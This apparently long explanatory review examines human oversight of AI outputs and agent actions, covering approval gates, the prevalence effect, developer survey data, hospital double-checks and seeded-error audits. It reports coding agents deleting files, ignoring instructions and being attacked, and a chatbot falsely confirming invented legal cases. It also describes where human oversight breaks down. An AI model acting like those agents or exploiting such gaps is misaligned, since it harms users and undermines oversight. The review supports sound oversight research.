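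Reviewers can use a rating to see which items need attention. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. The design partly matches that of the earlier trial, but here all the physicians received the faulty advice. The treatment group also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families produced the rating.

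The treatment group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score combines cases with sound and faulty advice, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from fewer missed errors, or whether doctors distrusted sound advice more often. The trial tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown.

The traffic light works as an automated second reviewer. It gives the doctor little extra to read, but it can only warn about errors that the three models detect. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong recommendation, which may be worse than seeing no light.

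### Showing effects instead of commands

Developers who approve a coding agent's commands often see only the text of the command, which may not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command meant to delete old build files and recompile a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove only temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

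Wu and colleagues tested how much it helps to show the approver a command's effects. Their approvers were language models, so the results do not measure human performance, but they do show what an approver can recognise from different kinds of information. The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a program that destroyed a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless program. An approver who sees only the request and the command cannot tell the twins apart.

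In some versions of the test, a model predicted the command's effects from its text and the files it referred to. In others, the system ran the command in an isolated copy of the project and reported what changed. If the approver then blocked the command, the system restored the earlier state.

| Information given to the approver | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
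| Full dialogue with the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

When the approver had no evidence of a command's effects, more context reduced harm but made it block more safe commands. Predicted effects reduced harm further but did not change the number of false alarms, because a prediction could not establish whether the command was safe. Observed effects almost eliminated false alarms. When the approver read the dialogue as well as the observed effects, the results were slightly worse, with eight harmful outcomes instead of one. Each task ran only once, so this difference needs confirmation.

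Running a command in the isolated copy added only about half a second if the approver allowed it and 1.5 seconds if the approver blocked it. The approver's decision took about as long as before. But good evidence did not make up for a weak approver. When Wu and colleagues used a less capable model as the approver, showing it the observed effects reduced its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

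The database company could run each deletion on a copy of the database and show Anna and Ben the records that actually disappear, including an active customer missing from the agent's summary. They would still have to read the list, which takes a person much longer than a language model. We therefore can't assume that human reviewers would make the same gains until an experiment has tested this.

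### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Half of the recommendations or answers were wrong in several of these experiments, as were 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study. In the database example, only 1% of requests are harmful. This difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for target objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did.

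The effect also appears in professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

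One cause is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that they demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, shows why this can be reasonable. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a reviewer should reject a request when

how much likelier the evidence is if the request is harmful > (sound requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

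In a hypothetical example, approving a harmful request does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If half of the requests are harmful, Ben, the reviewer, should reject a request even when the evidence is up to ten times as likely to appear in a sound request as in a harmful one. If only 1% are harmful, he should reject a request only if the evidence is at least 99 ÷ 10 = 9.9 times as likely to appear in a harmful request as in a sound one.

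To turn this into error rates, suppose that Ben feels some degree of suspicion about each request. His suspicion varies from request to request along a bell curve, and is two standard deviations higher on average for harmful requests.

| Harmful requests | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 56% |
| 10% | 15% | 17% |
| 1% | 56% | 2% |

Ben can tell harmful and sound requests apart equally well in all three rows, and only his willingness to reject changes. If he kept the standard from the top row when 1% of requests were harmful, he would catch almost every harmful request but also reject about 550 of the 990 sound ones in every 1,000, which few companies would accept. With the standard in the bottom row, 5.6 harmful deletions per 1,000 requests get through, far more than Goal 2 allows.

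Telling Ben to be careful may therefore not be enough to reduce his misses, because he has good reasons for his standard. The company can make false alarms less disruptive, for example by letting him ask the agent a question instead of rejecting the whole request. It can also give him evidence that separates harmful requests from sound ones more clearly, which reduces both misses and false alarms.

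Expectations alone may have a similar effect. Lijo's AI reviewer checked much less when it believed errors were rare, even though the actual error rate was the same.

An experiment with many planted errors can thus make a procedure look safer than it is. Suppose Ben misses 8% of harmful requests in a session where half of the requests are harmful. With 10 harmful requests per 1,000 in daily work, the company would expect 0.8 harmful deletions and conclude that he meets Goal 2 alone. In the mammography study, the miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. If Ben's rises by the same factor, it will be 20% in daily work, and two harmful deletions will get through. Both studies had people search images, so the factor may differ when people compare a list with a work order.

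### Other differences between experiments and daily work

Reviewers are probably more careful in an experiment than usual, because they know that researchers are watching them and that the task is to find errors. In the third Magentic-UI study, many participants redid the task themselves in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this evened out the results of the two interfaces. Several participants said they would not make the same effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

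Low stakes may have the opposite effect, leading some participants to check less than they would at work. A doctor who misdiagnoses a written case harms no patient, and an employee who accepts the wrong price for an aquarium pass loses no money. The experiments alone cannot show which influence is stronger.

Most participants also use the system for only about an hour, whereas a reviewer at work may have seen it give good results for months. Dratsch and colleagues imitated this history by first showing participants ten correct suggestions. Spatola reports that in his own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. A short experiment with a new system may therefore underestimate how often experienced users miss errors.

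Evidence from real consultations is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. If the specialists had copied its assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from those of colleagues who worked without it. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans.

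The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence about miss rates, because the researchers planted no errors and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot was usually right and the doctors reached the same conclusions themselves. The trial shows that strong automation bias in an experiment need not produce a visible change in practice, but it does not show how these doctors would respond to a wrong assessment.

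A company could remove many of these differences by testing its own reviewers on its own requests, with as few errors as in daily work, but this takes many requests. At an error rate of 1%, Ben would have to review 2,000 requests to encounter 20 planted errors, which would take about 167 hours at 12 requests an hour. If he then missed 5 of the 20, his true miss rate could still be anywhere between about 11% and 47%. Researchers use high error rates in short experiments because realistic rates require so much reviewing time. A realistic rate is practical for a company only if it plants the errors among requests that its reviewers have to check anyway.

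## Field studies and incidents

Field researchers can rarely measure what share of errors reviewers miss, but they can find out whether reviewers did the required checks at all. The most exact measurements come from hospitals, where observers have followed nurses and recorded each check. For AI systems, most of the evidence comes from software development, where people may approve an agent's actions many times a day.

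### What developers check

A developer using a coding agent can review both the code it writes and the actions it takes along the way, such as running a command or reading a file. An action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about both kinds of review in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

Of the developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, to 36% for using the internet and outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were nearly as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), and chance could easily explain the difference.

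In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may still differ in other ways, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings alone will improve review.

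Developers who inspected *diffs*, which compare the old and new versions of the code, were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the experiments in which AI approvers made better decisions when they saw a command's effects.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and the team discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions because they were incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. The 64% measures a habit of approving commands without close review, and some of those approvals may have been reasonable because the commands were familiar and harmless.

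Interviews help to explain how such habits develop. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers limited the agent's permissions in advance and planned the work with it, but rarely watched it work. When they reviewed the result, they used four shortcuts:

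- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- If the code passed its tests, they assumed it was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- In areas they did not know, they trusted the agent.

The first shortcut has the same weakness as the summary "412 inactive accounts", because the reviewer relies on the agent's own description. Tests are better evidence, but only of what they cover, and the agent sometimes writes them. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. As with two human reviewers, agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

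With the fourth shortcut, reviewers depend most on the agent where they are least able to judge its work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". The developer skipped no step, but could catch only errors that a beginner would recognise.

Other developers were stricter. One approved the code line by line because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Several relaxed their checks for prototypes, where an error would do little damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the workload, not as laziness. For example, when an agent corrects one mistake, it may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again.

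The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to ignore the agent until it had finished. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how people supervise an agent that works for hours.

### Approvals and interruptions in usage data

Anthropic can directly observe how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

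Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Newer users did so in 5% of *turns* (the stretches of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops), and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that people don't necessarily give up oversight as they gain experience, but shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

Interruptions might also increase because users who switch on automatic approval can no longer stop the agent by rejecting an action, so they have to interrupt it. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore not a count of prevented accidents. The groups also contain different people, and those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their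 750th session.

Interrupting an agent also cannot replace an approval gate for irreversible actions. If Anna and Ben only watched the database agent, it could finish a deletion before they reacted, which would violate Goal 1. Watching may be enough for actions that people can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers were irreversible, and that 73% had some human involvement. But an AI model classified these actions, often without information about the rest of the customer's system.

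Six months later, Anthropic published figures on individual decisions in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request.

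An approval rate of 97% does not show how well people review. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer might reject those 10 and another 20 that look doubtful, approving 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random without reading anything would also approve 97%, but would miss 97% of the dangerous requests on average. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe commands.

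The comparison with plans somewhat supports this suspicion, since it shows that users object when they are engaged. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while a routine command gives them little to disagree with. Planted errors provide stronger evidence. In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making "auto mode", in which a program decides which actions to block, the default for many customers. The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

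This comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because they contained blocked commands, the share with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, and he points out that auto mode let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

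### More code than reviewers can read

Developers usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed.

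They reached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of all pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
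| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. The percentages also understate the change, because the total number of pull requests had tripled. If the percentages cover roughly the same periods as the growth figure, then for every 11 pull requests that no human had reviewed before, there were now about 99. For every 39 pull requests with a human comment before, there were now about 65, a much smaller increase than the increase in code.

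He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive human review, and they received about 9% more comments. Review coverage fell for both kinds as the workload grew, as one would expect when requests arrive faster than reviewers can inspect them.

Some reviews were missing because management decided, towards the end of the period, to send certain pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. That code went live without a person having read it, but no reviewer had skipped a required step. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily a nominal review either, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

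The extra code did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden decline, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Less review could also mean that people discover fewer faults, so the figures don't show that the lost reviews were unnecessary.

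*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or work on AI topics. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The lower rate may come from a small number of people who submit a lot of code.

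*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. People with little responsibility for the existing code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project did. For code written without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

### Double-checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them to a patient. The rule has the same form as Goal 1 and aims to prevent one person's mistake from causing harm. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the observations with the patient's records to find errors.

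The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 36 | 1% |
| A "primed" check | 3,296 | 93% |
| An incomplete check or none | 231 | 6% |

In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that can influence the second, such as the result of a dose calculation. The second nurse may then confirm that result instead of working it out from the doctor's order. The form would show two signatures either way, so the hospital could have reported that its nurses followed the rule more than 90% of the time, although almost none of the checks were independent.

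Where the rule applied, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether they work. It does show that a primed check gives much less protection than expected from two people whose errors are independent.

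When nurses double-checked a dose without being required to by the hospital, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The checks may not have caused the difference, because nurses may have chosen to double-check when they doubted a dose or had more time. People may also check more thoroughly when they see a reason to than when they follow a routine.

Simulations show how a double-check can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, and all of them reached the simulated patient. Fourteen were misjudgements, in which the nurses checked the faulty step but did not recognise the error. In the other 15, the check did not cover the faulty step. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors* carried out a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

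Some studies do link double-checking to fewer errors:

- *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses for prescriptions that staff had double-checked.
- *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey at eight teaching hospitals in Ethiopia, found errors to be about three and a half times as likely among anaesthetists who did not always double-check their drugs.

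These associations may have other causes, since careful people could be more likely to check and less likely to make errors in the first place. The Ethiopian study also relied on anaesthetists' reports of their own mistakes.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units for newborns, shows how comparing reported errors between units can mislead. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units without any double-check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked every drug. If missing checks explained the first result, the units without any checks should have done worst. The units may have differed in how many errors they noticed or reported.

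The intensive care study cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent. A better rule would specify how to make the checks independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared drug with the original order before seeing or hearing anything about the first nurse's check. At the database company, hiding Anna's decision from Ben would therefore not be enough if the two discussed the list before both had decided.

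### 290 reports of file damage and leaks

Reports of damage help identify where review broke down. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode", from "you only live once", is a popular name for letting an agent act without asking. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not demonstrably harmed anyone.

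Zhong and colleagues assigned each report one or more causes. The AI model contributed to 168 reports, for example by pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring an instruction. The *harness*, the software that carries out the model's commands and is supposed to restrict them, contributed to 218. User review contributed to 105, or 36%.

In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had allowed actions without individual approval. These are failures of selection, since the harmful action never reached a reviewer. In 31 reports, the request for approval did not show the user what the command would do. These are failures of presentation, and closer reading of the request would not have helped. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever instructions the file contains. Some reports belong to both groups.

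Users may turn off a safeguard that blocks work they want done. In one incident, a user of the coding tool Cursor wanted an agent to clean up duplicate files, but a setting prevented the agent from deleting anything. The user switched the setting off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The setting could only block all deletions or allow them all. If the user could have allowed the agent to delete only a specific list of duplicates, the rest of the project would have remained protected.

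People may also discover damage too late to undo it. Where the reports gave this information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of the cases were at least partly unrecoverable. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them. It also asks for permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because a leaked password can't be made secret again.

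The 36% is not the probability that review fails, because the collection contains no cases in which a user read a request, noticed the danger and rejected it. Few people would publish a report about that. Some users may have published a report because the damage was spectacular or because they blamed the product. The 290 reports are useful for finding weak points, but they do not show how often agents or reviewers cause damage.

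### Three other incidents

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna denied claims. A program checked the tests and treatments on each claim against those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to company doctors, who could deny them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

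According to a report on Cigna's claim reviews, doctors made 300,000 decisions at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 working hours in total. No doctor can compare a claim with a medical record in that time, so the claims were reviewed in name only. The failure began with how the claims were presented, because a doctor who worked through a batch as intended would not see the evidence needed to disagree. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the program helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures. The program applied fixed rules, but a learning system with the same approval screen would have the same problem. The report does not establish a miss rate, since some of the denials may have been correct.

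In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline, a document cited court decisions that did not exist, and either of the two lawyers who worked on it could have caught the error. Steven Schwartz, who used ChatGPT for the research, asked it whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document without reading the decisions.

Schwartz checked for errors, but he used the same source that had produced them. LoDuca skipped his inspection and relied on Schwartz, much as Ben might rely on Anna. The airline's lawyers then searched for the decisions and could not find them. Unlike the first two reviewers, they had independent sources and a strong interest in exposing a mistake. In June 2023, the judge fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm $5,000. Lawyers have since submitted invented citations in many other cases, although anyone with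 access to a legal database can check whether a decision exists.

Human review worked in the third case, an incident connected with a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. A *maintainer*, a person who decides which changes a software project accepts, inspected malicious code and rejected it, as an approval gate requires. The case shows that a person can stop a dangerous change under real conditions, but one success is not enough to estimate how many similar changes a maintainer would miss.

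When reviewers catch a harmful request, the catch rarely becomes public. The rejected request usually leaves only a log entry, and nobody finds out what harm it would have caused. Suppose one team reviews 100 harmful requests and catches 90, while another reviews 10 and catches none. If every missed request causes an incident, each team has 10 incidents. Judged only by incidents, the teams look equally good, although the first missed 10% of the harmful requests it reviewed and the second missed all of them.

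### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that a failing review procedure can be worse than having none. He examined 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms in decisions about people. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

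Green criticises policies that require people to review government algorithms. He cites research showing that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect, because they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right. He argues that the policies nevertheless make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. A human reviewer seems to answer the objection that an algorithm is unreliable or unfair, so officials do not have to fix it or give it up. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the reviewer.

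He therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine this justification, and the agency should need democratic approval.

The field evidence supports the first part of the argument to some extent. Nurses followed a double-checking rule but almost never checked independently, and doctors approved Cigna's denials with hardly any review. The second part is harder to test. Neither case shows that an organisation would have abandoned a flawed system if it could not have pointed to a human reviewer. To find out, researchers would have to compare what organisations adopt with and without an oversight requirement.

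Law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person often fails to correct errors, but point out that a person can also explain the decision to those it affects, treat them with respect, take responsibility, or deliberately slow the process down. A reviewer who misses many errors might still do some of this well. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which function the person should serve and to regulate the whole system so that the person can fulfil it. This reply does not help the database company much, because both of its goals are about preventing unchecked or harmful deletions.

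In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes that institutions should assume overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and limit the damage they can do. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, having several people decide together, and appointing them for limited periods. Green's proposal is similar in placing responsibility on the institution instead of the individual reviewer. However, the hospital study suggests that having several people decide will add little protection if they influence one another.

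Courts can also reject nominal review as a defence, as the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores shows. An oversight rule is less likely to legitimise a bad system if courts examine what the reviewers contributed. But courts usually do this only after someone complains, and a person who has been refused a loan or an insurance payment may not know that nobody read the file.

Green's demand for evidence in advance would avoid that delay. It would also require an organisation to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers catch under their usual time pressure and with the information they normally have. Training records and a list of approvals would no longer be enough, because Cigna's doctors were qualified and the nurses' double-checks were almost complete on paper.

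## Testing reviewers in a running system

Auditors face a similar problem when they examine a company's financial controls, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. A control is well *designed* if it would prevent or reveal errors when people carry it out as intended. It *operates effectively* if the right people carried it out as often as required throughout the period in question. AICPA (2019), the professional body of American accountants, defines an audit of financial controls as covering both design and operation. Under the US standard for such audits, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, auditors test whether controls operate effectively before they give an opinion on them.

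Formal proofs and workflow checks concern design. They can establish that the agent deletes nothing without two approvals, but not that Anna and Ben read last month's lists. An article on the legal website Mondaq applies the auditors' distinction to AI policies that promise "human review". It separates the promise, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism worked. For the database, the mechanism includes the gate, the time Ben has for each list, and his freedom to reject it. The article warns that a thoroughly documented process can still be ineffective.

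Asking staff whether they follow a procedure is not enough, according to Open Exam Prep's *Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for accountancy exams. Auditors also observe the work, inspect records, look into exceptions and *reperform* the control (carry it out again themselves). A company can test its reviewers in much the same way.

### Seeded errors and blind second reviews

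To test Anna and Ben with seeded errors, the company adds requests with known faults to their normal queue, such as a list that includes accounts closed during 2020. The reviewers know that tests occur, but not which requests are tests. A separate program tracks the seeded requests and discards each one after the decision. The share of seeded requests that Ben approves estimates his miss rate with his real screen, workload and deadlines, which a laboratory experiment cannot fully reproduce.

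A seeded request can get through because Ben misread the list, approved it without reading it or never answered before a timeout. Seeding detects all three failures (misjudgements, nominal reviews and skipped steps) but can't tell them apart. The gate's log can help with this, since Ben's review was nominal if he never opened the list, and he probably misjudged it if he spent five minutes on it. The company should also count how many seeded requests get past both reviewers, because this measures their joint miss rate without any assumption about whether their errors are independent.

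In a blind second review, another person checks a random sample of real requests without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Someone with more expertise then settles any disagreements. This method can reveal the agent's real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to seed. But harmful requests are rare, so the sample has to be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of approved requests are harmful, roughly the limit in Goal 2, the company would need about 3,000 approved requests in which the second reviewer finds nothing harmful. If that reviewer misses 20% of harmful requests, the company would need about 3,750.

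The second review catches a misjudgement unless both reviewers make the same one. It catches a reviewer who approved a request without reading it only if the request was harmful. If Ben approves a sound list without reading it, the second reviewer will still agree with him.

If the gate hides each decision until both reviewers have decided, the database company already has a blind second review of every request. Suppose Anna correctly rejects 20 harmful requests in three months, and Ben approves 4 of them. His miss rate is about 20% on the requests that Anna caught. His overall miss rate is probably higher, since those requests are likely to be easier to catch.

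### Override rates and review logs

The *override rate* is the share of a machine's outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. If 1% of the agent's requests are harmful and Ben rejects only 0.2% of all requests, he has missed at least 80% of the harmful ones, even if all his rejections were correct:

miss rate ≥ 1 − override rate ÷ machine's error rate

A low override rate can be a sign of poor review, but a higher rate is little evidence of good review, since the reviewer may be rejecting sound requests. The comparison also cannot show why he rejects too few. He may approve requests without reading them, or he may read everything and never notice accounts closed during 2020.

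Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is too strict over a short period, because at an error rate of 1% there is a 60% chance that none of 50 requests is harmful. For 300 requests the chance is only 5%, so the company should investigate if Ben has rejected none of them. The company also needs an up-to-date error rate for the agent, for example from blind second reviews, because an update to the agent can change the rate.

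Logs can record whether Ben opened the list, how much of it appeared on his screen and how long he took. At half a second per record, reading 412 records takes almost three and a half minutes, so if Ben approves the list after 20 seconds, he cannot have read it all. Short review times also exposed the nominal reviews at Cigna. A long review time is weaker evidence that Ben read the list, since he may have left it open during lunch.

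| Test | Misjudgement | Skipped step | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Detects it | Detects it if a seeded request gets through | Detects it if the reviewer approves a seeded request |
| Blind second review | Detects it unless both reviewers make the same mistake | Detects it only if a harmful request gets through | Detects it only if the request was harmful |
| Override rate compared with error rate | Suggests it if it is frequent | Suggests it if it is frequent | Suggests it if it is frequent |
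| Time and access logs | Cannot detect it | Detects it if the step normally leaves a record | Detects it if the reviewer was too fast or never opened the evidence |

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose Ben's true miss rate is 10%. He then catches each seeded error with a probability of 90%, and catches *n* in a row with a probability of 0.9ⁿ. For 28 errors this is 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%. If he catches 29 out of 29, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that his miss rate is below 10%. For any other limit *m*, the number he has to catch without a miss is

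n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − m)

For a limit of 1%, he has to catch 299 out of 299.

Each miss raises the number of seeded errors the company needs. To show that the miss rate is below 10%:

| Errors missed | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 76 |

If Ben misses 3 out of 60, his measured miss rate is 5%, but the company cannot yet claim that his true miss rate is below 10%. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 10% would do at least this well 14% of the time, and the 95% upper limit on Ben's true miss rate is 12.4%.

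The company also has to set the number of seeded errors in advance. If it plans 29 but extends the test to 46 whenever the reviewer misses one, a reviewer who misses 10% of errors passes 7% of the time instead of 5%. A further extension would raise that chance more.

A failed test does not prove that the reviewer is poor. A reviewer who misses only 5% of errors has a 23% chance of catching all 29 errors in a test.

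The 10% limit suits the database example because if 10 in 1,000 requests are harmful, Goal 2 allows one through, so Anna and Ben together may miss 10%. The company could test this with 29 seeded requests, and Anna or Ben would have to reject each one. If 3% of the requests in the queue are seeded, reaching 29 takes about 80 hours of reviewing at 12 requests an hour, while reaching 299 takes about 830 hours. The company could reach 299 sooner by combining several reviewers' results, but the average might hide one reviewer who misses half.

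### Using a reviewer with known error rates

Once the company has measured Ben's error rates, it can use his decisions to test the agent. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, worked out how to do this for AI judges. Developers often have a language model judge thousands of outputs to find out whether another model's failure rate is below a safety limit. Feng and colleagues use a small set of human-labelled outputs to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then adjust the limit:

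expected rejection rate at the limit = false alarm rate + (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate) × limit

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 5% of the agent's requests are harmful, and that Ben has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%. At the 5% limit, he would reject 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 13.5% of requests. If the company treated his rejection rate as the rate of harmful requests, it would fail an agent that is safe enough. A lenient judge can cause a more dangerous mistake. If 10% of requests are harmful, a judge who misses 60% of them and raises no false alarms rejects only 4% of all requests, so the agent appears to meet the limit.

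The company knows Ben's error rates only approximately, so the test needs a safety margin. Feng and colleagues set the pass mark at

t − 1.645 × √[ t(1 − t)/N + L² × m(1 − m)/h + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f)/s ]

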